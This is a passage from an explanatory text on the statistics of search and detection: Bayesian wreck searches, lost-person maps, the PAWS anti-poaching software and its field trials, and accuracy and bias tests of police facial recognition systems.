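A searched area can become likely again when searches elsewhere fail, as a simplified example with invented starting probabilities shows. Suppose the wreck is equally likely to be inside or outside the area the hydrophones covered. If they had a 0.77 chance of detecting it inside that area and heard nothing, the probability that it is there falls to 19%. If sonar with a 0.9 chance of detection then searches everywhere else and finds nothing, that probability rises to 70%. If the planners had marked the covered area as cleared,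 its probability would have been zero, and no number of empty searches elsewhere would have raised it. The statistician Welsh (2014) argues in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the real search would not have found the wreck if the analysts had assumed that a searched area could not contain it.

Stone and colleagues think the beacons failed, because the one recovered beacon produced no signal when tested with a charged battery. The BEA calls its examination inconclusive because it took place more than two years after the accident. Nobody recorded the raw sound from the towed hydrophones, so it could not be checked later for a faint signal. Whether or not the beacons failed, the real chance of detection over the wreck was probably much lower than the planners assumed in 2009.

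The drift calculation was at least as important a mistake in 2010. Stone writes that the oceanographers' rectangle lay in a very low-probability part of his own team's drift map. He and his co-authors say that not using Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year. Welsh credits the analysts more than the method, which accounts only for the uncertainties that someone chooses to include.

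Aircraft had searched the surface for almost six days and found no debris, which was very unlikely according to the detection tables. The analysts therefore assumed a 70% chance that this search had been useless for reasons they did not know. A search leader could discount the claimed detection rate of a new AI image spotter in the same way. If the claimed rate is 80%, and there is a 30% chance that something unforeseen has made the software useless in these conditions, the working figure is 56%. Crews should also keep their drone pictures, so that a person or better software can check the likeliest area again without another flight.

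### Maps of lost people

The simplest lost-person map is a circle, with a radius based on how far similar lost people have travelled. It ignores cliffs, lakes and paths, and its size can change abruptly from one category of person to the next. Ewers and colleagues note that the radius containing 95% of lost children aged 12 to 15 is 5.65 times the radius for children aged 10 to 12, which makes the area about 32 times as large.

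In one model, each simulated walker keeps the same goal for up to 10 kilometres. The software draws travel times from records of how long lost hikers kept moving, and marks where the walker would be after each one. To check the method, the researchers simulated 50,000 walks on the Scottish island of Arran and compared the types of terrain and features where walkers ended up with those where rescuers had found real hikers. About 38% of simulated walkers ended on open ground, against 41% in the records, but the figures for buildings and trees differed greatly from the records.

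That check does not compare locations, so a map could pass it and still point to the wrong valley. The simulated walkers also stopped too soon, after an average of 0.75 hours compared with 1.06 in the records, partly because many of those heading for buildings or trees ended their walks early. A search leader who used the map without correcting for this would probably give too much weight to the ground near where the person was last seen.

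Other models vary the walkers' behaviour. In *Multi-UAV Search and Rescue in Wilderness Using Smart Agent-Based Probability Models* (2024), a simulated person chooses a move at every step, such as wandering at random, following a trail or climbing for a better view, and the resulting map guides several drones. *Modeling Human Movement in the Wilderness* (2025), a Virginia Tech dissertation, models both how lost people move and how ground teams search. The model of ground teams could help with the detection half of the formula.

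A drone also has to fly from one likely area to the next, and the basic formula doesn't account for this. In 1986 Richardson listed the need for a continuous search track among the problems that remained intractable. Ewers's doctoral thesis, *Optimising wilderness missing person search through the application of machine learning* (2026), addresses it with reinforcement learning, in which software improves its strategy by trial and error, here in simulated flights. The planner turns a probability map into a flight path. It outperformed one standard benchmark by more than 250%, and training it with more realistic flight dynamics led to more finds. Ewers leaves joining the map generator and the planner into one autonomous system to future work.

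Search professionals may not want a single best route. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions with eight police officers from five departments in Virginia. The officers start with the type of person who is missing. One estimated, for example, that searchers find about half of missing older adults on or beside pavements. The officers then add what the family knows, such as favourite places, and revise the plan whenever a team reports back, even if it found nothing.

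The researchers conclude that software should propose changes to a plan and show what changed, why, and what remains uncertain, so that the commander can accept, edit or reject each proposal. They also recommend presenting image detections as leads and letting officers adjust the sensitivity. The study involved only eight officers, who were discussing robots they had not used in a search, but the advice fits the mathematics. A commander who can see that the software assumes an 80% chance of detection in a wood full of undergrowth can correct that figure before the next team moves on.

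### Predicting snares from patrol records

Patrol planners have to interpret years of searches that found nothing. PAWS (the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) learns from rangers' records where they are likely to find snares and other signs of poaching. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) applied PAWS to two national parks in Uganda, Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth, and to Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. It divided each area into one-kilometre squares and the records into three-month periods. A record is positive if rangers saw signs of poaching in that square and period, and negative if they did not. The model's inputs include terrain, animal density, distance to roads and villages, and how much rangers patrolled the square in the previous period, since patrols may deter poachers.

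Positive records are rare. The paper reports up to 200 negatives for each positive, but its Srepok data has only 155 positives among 43,269 records, or about one in 280. A model that always predicted no poaching would match 99.6% of those records and be useless. The researchers therefore judged each model by how often it ranked a random positive record above a random negative one, where guessing scores 0.5.

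A record of a snare is reliable, but an empty record may mean only that rangers didn't search thoroughly. Poachers hide their snares, rangers walk only a few paths through each square, and in Srepok they patrol by motorbike. Suppose 10% of squares contain snares. If rangers find nothing in a square, the chance that it contains snares is still 8% after a quick patrol that detects snares 20% of the time, but about 1% after a thorough patrol that detects them 90% of the time. A model trained to treat both empty records as "no snares" would underestimate the risk in rarely patrolled areas.

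PAWS deals with this by combining several models, 20 for each Ugandan park and 10 for Srepok. Each model keeps every positive record but ignores empty records from squares where rangers covered less than a certain distance, and this cut-off differs from model to model. The method raised the ranking score by 0.10 on average. The version that most often did best had average scores between 0.70 and 0.78 in the three parks, so it would still put many pairs of squares in the wrong order.

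PAWS predicts the chance that rangers will find something in a square if they patrol it for a given distance. That chance already combines the probability of area and the probability of detection, so a square full of well-hidden snares can get a low score.

### Routes that allow for uncertainty

The models in this version of PAWS are Gaussian processes, which give a probability to every curve that might link a square's features to its risk. They assume that similar squares have similar risks. The fewer records there are from similar squares, the further apart the plausible curves lie, and the variance measures that spread. In Murchison Falls the variance was greatest in the south-east, where rangers had rarely patrolled.

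A common alternative is to train many decision trees and use the disagreement between them as the measure of uncertainty. When Xu and colleagues tried this on the Murchison Falls data, the disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the prediction itself, so it added almost no information. The Gaussian process's uncertainty had a correlation of −0.20 with its prediction.

The route planner scores each square as *g* × (1 − *βν*), where *g* is the predicted chance of a find for a given amount of patrolling, *ν* is the uncertainty from 0 to 1, and *β* is a setting from 0 to 1 that controls how much the uncertainty lowers the score. Suppose one square has a 30% predicted chance and an uncertainty of 0.8, and another has 20% and 0.1. The first square scores higher when *β* is 0 (0.30 against 0.20) but lower when *β* is 1 (0.06 against 0.18), and the two scores are equal when *β* is about 0.45.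 The software then looks for the routes with the highest total score, given that each patrol has to start and end at a ranger post and cross neighbouring squares in the time available.

The paper reports that allowing for uncertainty increases the detection of snares by 30% on average. That figure comes from scoring routes planned with and without that allowance using the formula above, including the penalty. Routes chosen to maximise a formula should score at least as well on it as routes chosen in another way, so the 30% is not evidence that rangers would find more snares. The field trials showed that the risk predictions separated high-risk from low-risk areas, but they did not compare the two kinds of route.

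It is also debatable whether planners should want the penalty. If the aim is to remove as many snares as possible over a year, a 30% chance of a find is better than a 20% chance, even if the 30% estimate is less certain. The researchers include the penalty because rangers have an incentive to choose patrols with more certain results. A stronger reason may be that software picking the best few squares out of thousands will tend to pick those where the model's estimate is too high, which are often squares with little data. In a search for a missing person, though, the penalty could steer a team away from a valley only because few people had been lost there before.

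### Exploration and randomness

The penalty also keeps rangers away from the places they know least about, so the records there stay thin. Planners can reserve some patrols for exploration, sending rangers somewhere partly to learn about it. Suppose patrols in a familiar square make a find 20% of the time. Rangers have never visited a second square, and they think its success rate is equally likely to be 5% or 30%, an average of 17.5%. For a single season, the familiar square is better. Over ten seasons, rangers could spend the first in the unknown square and then stay with whichever proved better. If one season is enough to tell, they would average 17.5% in the first season and 25% in the other nine, or about 24% overall.

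Xu and colleagues suggest using their uncertainty map to choose such patrols. They add that the effort is not worthwhile if penalizing uncertainty barely improves the planned routes' score, because better data would then hardly change the plan.

Exploration is useful only when later patrols can use what earlier ones learn. A mountain rescue team has to find one person now and should not search an unlikely area just to improve its records. Police do have later patrols that could use better records, and their records are biased too, because officers record more crime where they patrol more. But exploring a neighbourhood can lead police to stop more people they have no reason to suspect, a harm that rangers mostly avoid when they look for snares in an empty forest.

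Randomness solves a different problem, which is that poachers can learn the plan. A lost hiker has no reason to avoid rescuers, but a poacher who notices that rangers always visit the same valley will set snares in another. Suppose rangers can patrol only one of two valleys each day. A poacher gains 2 units a day in the rich valley or 1 in the poor one, but nothing in a valley that rangers patrol that day. If the rangers always choose the rich valley, the poacher takes 1 unit a day from the poor one. If they toss a coin, the poacher goes to the rich valley and gains 1 unit a day on average. If they patrol the rich valley on a random two-thirds of days and the poor one on the rest, the poacher averages two-thirds of a unit a day in either valley, which is the lowest the rangers can achieve. This works even if the poacher knows the proportions, as long as the poacher can't predict which valley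 the rangers will patrol on a given day.

PAWS similarly divides patrol effort among squares over many patrols, and rangers can use the resulting proportions for a random draw. The poacher in the example calculates perfectly, but PAWS uses past records to estimate how poachers respond to patrols. According to the PAWS paper, poaching patterns change as prices rise or parks hire more rangers, so the proportions need regular revision.

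Rangers can limit the draw to routes that are safe and worth walking. Many rivers in Srepok are impossible to cross in the wet season, so a planner should remove routes across them before the draw. A fresh report of poachers should override the draw.

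## Testing on recorded and staged data

Before anyone follows a planned route or acts on an alert, developers can test the system on recorded data, such as patrol records and photographs, or in staged trials where volunteers play the missing or wanted person. These tests put nobody at risk, and the testers know the right answer in every case. How well the tests predict real performance depends on how closely the test cases resemble real ones.

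### Building the test

Testers first write down the conditions in which the system will be used. For a gun detector at a school, these include which cameras it uses, how crowded the corridors get and how dark the car park is in winter. The testers then collect cases from every condition and report the results for each condition separately. Suppose a detector finds 98% of guns in daylight and 60% at night. If only one in twenty of the test images containing guns was taken at night, the overall score is 96%, which would mislead a school that holds evening matches.

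Most test cases should contain no target, because most of the system's input in use won't contain one. A gun detector should be tested on hours of ordinary video that includes phones, umbrellas and bags of crisps, and a drone's image spotter should be tested on pictures of boulders, sheep and empty hillside. A test made up only of guns or lost hikers can measure misses but not false alarms.

The testers also have to keep their test cases separate from the training data. Setting aside a random fifth of the data doesn't achieve this. Two video frames a second apart are almost identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the model can score well by remembering the scene. Poachers may likewise set snares in the same square for months, and a model that had only memorised those squares would still score well on a random sample from the same season. The best way to divide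 the data is to match how the model will be used. If a park will use it next year, the developers can train it on records up to a certain date and test it on later ones. If they want to offer it to a new park, they should test it on a park whose records weren't used in training.

To check calibration, testers group past cases by the stated probability and count how often the prediction came true. A map can pass this check overall and still be wrong for particular groups of people. Suppose that in each of 100 searches the map gave one area a 30% chance of containing the missing person, and the person was there 30 times. If 70 of the searches were for hikers, 28 of whom were in the area (40%), and 30 were for people with dementia, 2 of whom were (7%), then the 30% estimate was too low for hikers and too high for people with dementia. The check is also imprecise when there are few cases. Even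 if 30% were exactly right, the count in 100 searches would usually vary by chance between about 21 and 39.

### The police database test

The National Physical Laboratory took many of these precautions when it tested the software that searches the Police National Database. Its 401 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, were police cadets or came from agencies that supply actors and extras. Each had posed for a custody-style portrait and for phone and camera pictures indoors and outdoors, and nearly all had taken selfies.

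The testers put one portrait of each volunteer into a gallery of almost 180,000 real custody photographs and searched it with the volunteers' other pictures. They ran 3,513 searches this way, and another 3,914 with the volunteer's portrait left out, to see how often the software returned the wrong person.

With no threshold, the right portrait came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. But without a threshold the software always returns somebody, so every search for an absent person would produce a wrong face. At a threshold of 0.80, the software found the right person in 99.0% of searches and returned a wrong one in 2.7% of searches for absent people. At 0.75 the figures were 99.5% and 13.1%, and at 0.70 they were 99.8% and 32.6%.

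The Home Office has not said which threshold produced its figure of over 99%, so nobody outside government and the police can tell whether the corresponding false-match rate is closer to 3% or 33%.

The test pictures were also better than most pictures police submit. The faces were in focus, with the eyes visible and about 200 pixels apart. Police typically search with images from security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. According to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), images from security cameras are not accurate enough for the watchlist that London's live cameras use.

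Even small defects in a picture can lower a match score. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) ran other software, made by NEC, on similar pictures of nearly the same volunteers. The software always ranked the right person first, but in 13 of about 4,000 searches the true match scored lower than the highest score any stranger received in the whole test. The usual causes were glare on glasses or shadow over the eyes.

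Police could test a system on harder images by taking them from solved cases where other evidence, such as fingerprints, later established who the person was. The results would still overstate accuracy somewhat, because police probably solve a smaller share of cases with very poor images.

For 28 pictures with odd results, the laboratory's testers used a feature that lets an operator mark the eyes by hand. That is fair if police operators do the same. But correcting only the results that look wrong tends to raise the score, so it is better to set the rules for marking by hand before the test.

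### Errors by group

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. It was 1.5% for men and 3.8% for women. Misses followed a different pattern in the National Physical Laboratory's figures for six groups.

| Group | Right person found at 0.90 | Right person found at 0.80 | False matches at 0.80 | False matches at 0.75 |
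|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 3.0% | 20.9% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% | 38.5% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

A force choosing a threshold needs to consider both false matches and misses, because at 0.90 the test produced no false matches but the software missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. A false match mostly harms the person whose custody photograph the software wrongly returns, who is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture being searched. A miss does little harm to the person in the picture but may leave a crime unsolved.

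Some of these figures rest on very few people. The test included 60 Black women, and the margin of error on their 9.9% rate runs from about 5% to 15%. For White volunteers, the standard error is as large as the 0.04% rate, as would be expected if a single volunteer produced every false match. The widely quoted ratio of almost 100 between Black and White women could therefore easily be off by a factor of several, though the difference is clearly large.

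The laboratory generally treats a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. In Mansfield's trial of live cameras, the software recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time. A gap that large had a 5.1% probability of arising by chance, just above the conventional 5% cut-off, so the system passed. It would probably have failed a slightly larger trial with the same gap. It is better to publish each group's rate with its margin of error and let readers judge whether the gap matters.

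When a study tests many groups, some differences will look significant by chance. Essex Police stopped using its cameras after one study and waited for a second, and the two gave different results on significance. The force's ethics committee advised it not to favour either study.

### Why look-alikes get stronger as the gallery grows

Face-search software compares a face with every image in the gallery and returns the highest-scoring ones, so each stranger added to the gallery is another chance of a high score. If one stranger in 10 million would score above the threshold against a given face, the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns somebody is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^*N*, where *N* is the number of images.

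| Images in the gallery | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|
| 18,000 | 0.18% |
| 180,000 | 1.8% |
| 1.9 million | 17% |
| 19 million | 85% |

The chance of a false alert grows in proportion to the number of images on the watchlist, as long as that chance is small. The National Physical Laboratory used this rule to convert its results for the Essex cameras to realistic watchlist sizes. It estimated one false alert per 5,700 people for a watchlist of 18,000 images and one per 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800.

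Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, review earlier experiments on gallery size. As galleries grew, strangers' scores rose while true matches' scores stayed about the same. In one experiment with galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, accuracy fell by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in size.

One study put face recognition software's best wrong match into a photo line-up with five other faces. Witnesses were more likely to make a wrong identification, and more confident in it, when the wrong match came from a larger gallery. Showing a witness the software's candidate is therefore a weak check on the software.

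At a threshold of 0.85, the software falsely matched 0.2% of people who were not in the gallery in the police database test. If that rate scaled up evenly to the national database, which is about 105 times as large as the test gallery, it would be about 19%.

False matches would probably not scale evenly across groups, because the test gallery held about 30,000 images of each of the six groups and the real database is not balanced that way. In the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory lists, 1% of those arrested were Black women and 69% were White men. If the database has the same mix, it holds about six times as many images of Black women as the test gallery and over 400 times as many of White men. False matches for White men would increase far more than for Black women, and the gap between them could be much narrower in real searches than in the test. Mansfield rescaled results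 group by group for a watchlist with the mix of London's arrests. Doing the same here would be difficult, since White men had no false matches at 0.80 to scale up.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the software that the Home Office has bought as a replacement. On the same photographs, it made no errors at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale, because the highest score for a stranger was 3,051 and the lowest for a true match was 3,981. It is clearly a better algorithm, but the laboratory found that range by looking at the test scores. A larger gallery would raise the highest score for a stranger and blurred pictures would lower the scores for true matches, so the gap would narrow. Finding out where the software starts to fail would require testing it on new people and worse pictures.

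### A staged trial in real crowds

In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers joined the crowds at five real police deployments of live facial recognition, four in London and one in Cardiff. Mansfield reports that staff scanned a barcode worn by each volunteer after every walk past the cameras, giving about 4,000 passes. The volunteers were not on the real watchlist, because alerts on them would have disrupted the police operation. Testers saved the video and later ran it against a list that included the volunteers' photographs.

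At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 89% of passes. With slightly stricter face-detection settings it recognised 85%, and at a threshold of 0.64, which London and South Wales now use, it recognised 79%. Crowding reduced the rate from 91% to 85%. On the busiest day, the software recognised 77% of passes by people under 170 centimetres tall and 91% of passes by taller people, probably because others blocked the camera's view of shorter people.

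Testing after the event can make a system look better than it was in live use. On the hottest day of testing, the temperature in Cardiff reached 33°C and the cameras failed. Staff installed a replacement without the usual adjustments, and the software then recognised far fewer people. The testers changed the settings and reran the recorded video, which brought the rate back up, but police relying on the cameras that afternoon would have had the lower rate.

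The National Physical Laboratory tested the Essex software on the same footage. The software did worst on 7 July in Oxford Street, when it recognised 84% of passes. NEC's software recognised 90% that day and did worst on 16 July, which was crowded. Conditions that lower one system's recognition rate may therefore hardly affect another's, so a force that changes supplier needs to repeat the test.

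All five days were sunny, so the trial could not measure the effect of rain or darkness. The volunteers had barely aged since being photographed for the study, and the testers had asked them not to look down at their phones while walking towards the cameras. A wanted man whose custody photograph is six years old, and who has seen the police signs, would be harder to recognise.

### Faces or alerts

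The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a false-alert rate of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025, which is 10 people out of more than three million faces. UK Parliament POST reports 2,077 alerts, so about one in every 200 alerts that officers received was wrong (0.5%), even though a passer-by had only about one chance in 300,000 of triggering a false alert. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. The force later reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year", a difference that chance could easily explain.

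A useful deployment and a useless one can have the same false alert rate per face. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial at London railway stations went on to scan more than 500,000 faces, still with only one false match, but that no arrests came directly from the technology. In Croydon, fixed cameras scanned 470,000 faces and also produced one false alert, but police made arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

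Neither London percentage measures how many wanted people the system missed. In Mansfield's trial, the system recognised listed people on 79% to 89% of their passes by the camera, at the thresholds police have used. If it does as well on real streets, the 2,067 true alerts imply roughly 250 to 550 passes by listed people that raised no alert. The real number is probably higher, because wanted people have a reason to hide their faces.

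The percentages also depend on how police classify alerts. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed true alerts. In Wigan on 4 March 2026, the force counted all three alerts as true, including one that was unconfirmed.

The two figures also don't show differences between groups. Of the ten people wrongly flagged, eight were Black, but the force told the BBC that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Its significance depends on what share of the passers-by were Black. If one in five were, eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on Black people by chance less than one time in 10,000. If half were, it would happen about one time in 18. The force may have used another comparison, such as false alerts as a share of each group's alerts, but nobody can check unless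 it publishes the numbers.

### How many clean trials are enough

A system that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If it makes an error with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate consistent with an error-free test is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, that rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

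Showing a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials with no false alarms. A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 474,000. A system whose true rate is 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a false alarm, and even a system with a rate of 1 in a million would produce at least one about a quarter of the time, so developers should plan for more than 300,000 trials.

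Immigration officers' cameras at the port of Holyhead raised no false alerts among about 7,500 faces in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. That puts the rate below about 1 in 2,500, within the trial's target of 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate as low as London's 1 in 300,000 would take 120 times as many scans without a false alert.

The rule assumes independent trials, and repeated pictures of one person are not independent. The police database test had 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, but the margin of error on its overall false-match rate is about what 1,000 independent searches would give. In Mansfield's trial, all 12 false alerts at the 0.60 threshold came from seven people. A school that scans the same 1,000 pupils for a year would collect many thousands of trials and still know little about how the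 system performs on anyone else.

A larger gallery can reduce the number of passes a test needs. With a gallery of 178,000 images and a threshold of 0.64, the trial produced no false alerts in about 4,000 passes. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the false-alert rate with that gallery was below 0.075%. Dividing that by 17.8 for a watchlist of 10,000 images gives a limit of about 0.004%, which agrees with Mansfield's.

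The same rule applies to misses, but the trials are harder to collect. To show that a gun detector misses fewer than 1% of guns, testers would have to stage a gun appearing about 300 times, in varied places and light, and the detector would have to catch it every time.

### Hidden volunteers and dummies

Search teams can measure how well a drone finds people by hiding volunteers or dummies in the search area. The dummies have to be warm if the drone uses a thermal camera. The crew should not know where the targets are, and some areas should be empty so that the crew does not come to expect a target in every one. Testers should also record why each miss occurred, because a flight path that never passed over the target needs a different fix from software that failed to flag it.

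Suppose testers place dummies at measured distances from the drone's flight line. The drone finds 90% of those within 10 metres on either side, 50% of those between 10 and 20 metres away and 10% of those between 20 and 30. Multiplying each band's 10-metre width by its detection rate and adding up both sides gives 2 × (9 + 5 + 1) = 30 metres, which search theorists call the sweep width. The drone finds as many targets as a detector that saw everything in a strip 30 metres wide and nothing outside it.

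If the drone then flies 20 kilometres over one square kilometre, it sweeps the equivalent of 60% of the area. With perfectly spaced lines, the probability of detection would be at most 60%. If the lines fall at random, Koopman's theory gives 1 − *e*^−0.6, or about 45%. A search leader can use that figure to update the map after an empty search. Forest, moor and scree each need their own sweep width.

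The number of dummies limits how much the leader can conclude. If the drone finds all 30 dummies on open moor, the miss rate there could still be as high as 10%, so an empty sweep should reduce that area's weight on the map by at most a factor of ten.

### What a laboratory test cannot reveal

Volunteers in a staged search stay where the testers put them, but a lost child may hide from strangers and an injured climber may have crawled under a rock. A crew that expects to find a dummy within the hour also probably watches the screen more closely than a tired crew on the third night of a real search.

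The National Physical Laboratory's evaluations measure what the algorithm returns and leave out the officers who check its matches. They therefore cannot show whether an operator would reject a false match or an investigator would arrest somebody because of it. A laboratory test also cannot detect a watchlist entry that should have been removed or a poacher who moves to another valley after noticing new patrols, and it cannot predict how many wanted people will walk past a camera.

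## Testing in the field

A system can do well in every laboratory test and still change nothing, because its users would have gone to the same places without it. When police in Shreveport, Louisiana, received maps of predicted property crime in 2012, some officers said they already knew where the hot spots were, according to RAND, the research organisation that evaluated the project. Only a field trial can show whether officers prevent more crime with the maps than without them.

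### From silent running to a limited rollout

In silent running, the system processes live data while staff work as usual and nobody acts on its output. This exposes faults that recorded data can hide, such as a delayed video feed. It also allows a fair test of crime forecasts, since no patrol has acted on them.

Kent Police in England compared an algorithm with a police analyst for 58 days in early 2013. Each chose 20 boxes, 150 metres square, for every 12-hour shift in two districts, and officers received neither set. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports that the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% of the crimes in Maidstone and 6.8% in Sevenoaks, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's. The boxes covered about 0.1% of the land.

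Silent running takes more work for a system that raises alerts, because someone has to check later which alerts were right. The next day, a reviewer can check the video from each alert, along with some video that produced no alert, to estimate misses. A live search needs an exception to the silence. If the software marks what looks like a person in a ravine, a second operator should tell the search leader at once and log the time. The log would still show whether the software found the person before the crew did.

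In a blinded trial, the people acting on a system's output don't know which areas it rates as risky or which maps it produced. Without blinding, rangers may search a valley harder because they know it is rated high-risk, and so find more there. Officers have to know about a gun alert, so blinding them is impractical, but the people who later judge whether the response was right don't need to know what prompted it.

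In a limited rollout, some teams, districts or shifts get the system while others work as usual. If a rescue service can equip only three of its twelve teams each quarter, it can choose the order by lot and compare the equipped teams with those still waiting.

### The anti-poaching trials

Researchers have tested the predictions of PAWS, the anti-poaching software, in blinded trials in three parks. An earlier one-month trial in the Queen Elizabeth park was inconclusive. Rangers found more evidence of poaching than the historical average in the areas the model suggested, but Xu and colleagues point out that the trial had no control group, so other changes could explain part of the increase.

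*Taking it for a Test Drive*, by Gholami, Ford and colleagues, describes a larger trial in Queen Elizabeth. The researchers listed 544 possible patrol areas, each three kilometres by three and within five kilometres of a ranger post. They classed an area as high-risk if the model predicted snaring in at least five of its nine squares. They then chose 27 areas that did not overlap, 5 high-risk and 22 low-risk. The assignment was not random, because the model's predictions determined each area's group. Rangers patrolled about 452 kilometres in these areas over five months without knowing which group each area belonged to.

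Xu and colleagues used three risk groups in Murchison Falls and Srepok and hid them from the rangers. In Murchison Falls they chose two-by-two-kilometre blocks that rangers had rarely patrolled. In Srepok they discarded the half of the blocks with the most past patrolling. They then chose five blocks from each of the top, middle and bottom fifths of predicted risk, following the park manager's criteria on access and protection. Rangers there received the coordinates of each block's centre.

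| Park | Predicted risk | Distance patrolled (km) | Finds | Finds per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, 2016–17 | High | 130 | 15 | 11.6 |
| | Low | 322 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Murchison Falls, 2017–18 | High | 269 | 23 | 8.6 |
| | Medium | 115 | 12 | 10.4 |
| | Low | 58 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Srepok, 2018–19 | High | 175 | 21 | 12.0 |
| | Medium | 181 | 7 | 3.9 |
| | Low | 173 | 0 | 0 |

In Queen Elizabeth, a find is a sighting of snaring, while in the other two parks it is a one-kilometre square where rangers saw signs of poaching in a given trial period.

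Gholami and colleagues report that rangers in Queen Elizabeth found twelve times as much per kilometre in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk areas, but they used rounded figures, and the unrounded ratio is about nine. The result also depends heavily on one area. Only two of the five high-risk areas had any finds, and the published standard deviation implies that one of them had 12 of the group's 15 finds. Three of the 22 low-risk areas had finds. If the five areas with finds were distributed at random among the 27, at least two would be in the high-risk group about 22% of the time.

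In Murchison Falls, rangers found signs of poaching in 43% of the high-risk squares they patrolled, 22% of the medium-risk ones and 13% of the low-risk ones. If the squares were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time, but neighbouring squares are not independent. Rangers also walked about 5 kilometres per high-risk square and 2.5 per low-risk square, and they find more snares when they walk farther. Per kilometre, they had the most finds in medium-risk areas. That measure is biased against the high-risk squares, because each square counts only once however much rangers find there, so the true difference probably lies between the per-square and per-kilometre results.

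The researchers suggest that rangers walked more in high-risk areas because they already sensed where poaching was likely. If so, the model's predictions were right but may have given the rangers little new information.

The best evidence that the predictions work comes from Srepok. Rangers covered almost the same distance in each risk group and found signs of poaching in 21 high-risk squares and no low-risk ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that rangers can confidently spend less time in the low-risk areas. That is reasonable for the next few patrols, but poachers might move in if rangers stopped coming.

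Rangers in Srepok also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in an average month. The increase is weak evidence that the software helped, because the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. Many of the snares also probably came from outside the test blocks, since rangers found poaching in 32 squares that month but in only 19 squares within the test blocks over two months.

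None of these trials compared patrols planned with the model to patrols rangers planned themselves. The closest comparison is with the rate across all of Queen Elizabeth the previous winter, about 4 finds per 100 kilometres, which was a third of the rate in the high-risk areas. A better comparison may come from pilots that *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) proposes for Murchison Falls and Nigeria's Cross River National Park. In the pilots, rangers would spend similar effort in each risk group. If the results were conclusive, a wider rollout would compare the model's guidance with rangers' intuition.

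### Whether patrols reduce poaching

Even a perfect ranking of areas would not show that patrols reduce poaching, because poachers can replace their snares or move elsewhere. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) reports that when rangers found more illegal activity in a place, there was less of it there later. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) also found that patrols in Queen Elizabeth deterred poaching in the patrolled squares but made it more likely in neighbouring ones, which suggests that some poachers moved. A trial that measured only the patrolled squares would count this movement as a reduction in poaching.

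Past patrols are a poor basis for estimating deterrence because rangers tend to go where they expect poachers. Guo, Xu and Perrault (2022), in *Patrols Deter Poachers*, instead used the Murchison Falls trial, which had changed where rangers went. They matched places with similar patrol histories but different patrolling during the trial, estimated how much poaching rangers had missed, and compared later poaching.

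Each extra unit of patrolling lowered the log odds of poaching by 0.313 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.578), which means the odds fell by about 27% (5% to 44%). If a square had a 20% chance of poaching, the extra patrolling would lower it to about 15.5% (12% to 19%). Patrols probably deter poachers, but the effect could be small. The estimate also depends on the matched places being alike, since nobody chose them at random.

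A talk abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events site, reports a larger effect from 12 years of Murchison Falls data. An extra kilometre of patrol in a square kilometre cut the chance of poaching there in the next month by 45.0%, though the abstract gives no uncertainty interval. It also estimates that better allocation of patrols could increase deterrence by up to 46.6%. The second figure comes closest to measuring what planning software could add, but it is a calculation that no field trial has tested.

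There is little evidence on how well patrols work in general. According to Rytwinski, Pickles and colleagues (2026), in *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation*, nobody had systematically examined whether patrols reduce threats to wildlife. Arrest counts don't show whether poaching has fallen. *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching* (2025) found no statistical evidence that enforcement reduced poaching in reserves where it had contributed to more than 700 arrests. Dehorning 2,284 rhinos cut poaching by about 78% and used 1.2% of the budget. A park deciding whether to buy patrol software should therefore consider testing it against a different kind of protection, as well as against ordinary patrols.

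### Randomised trials of predictive policing

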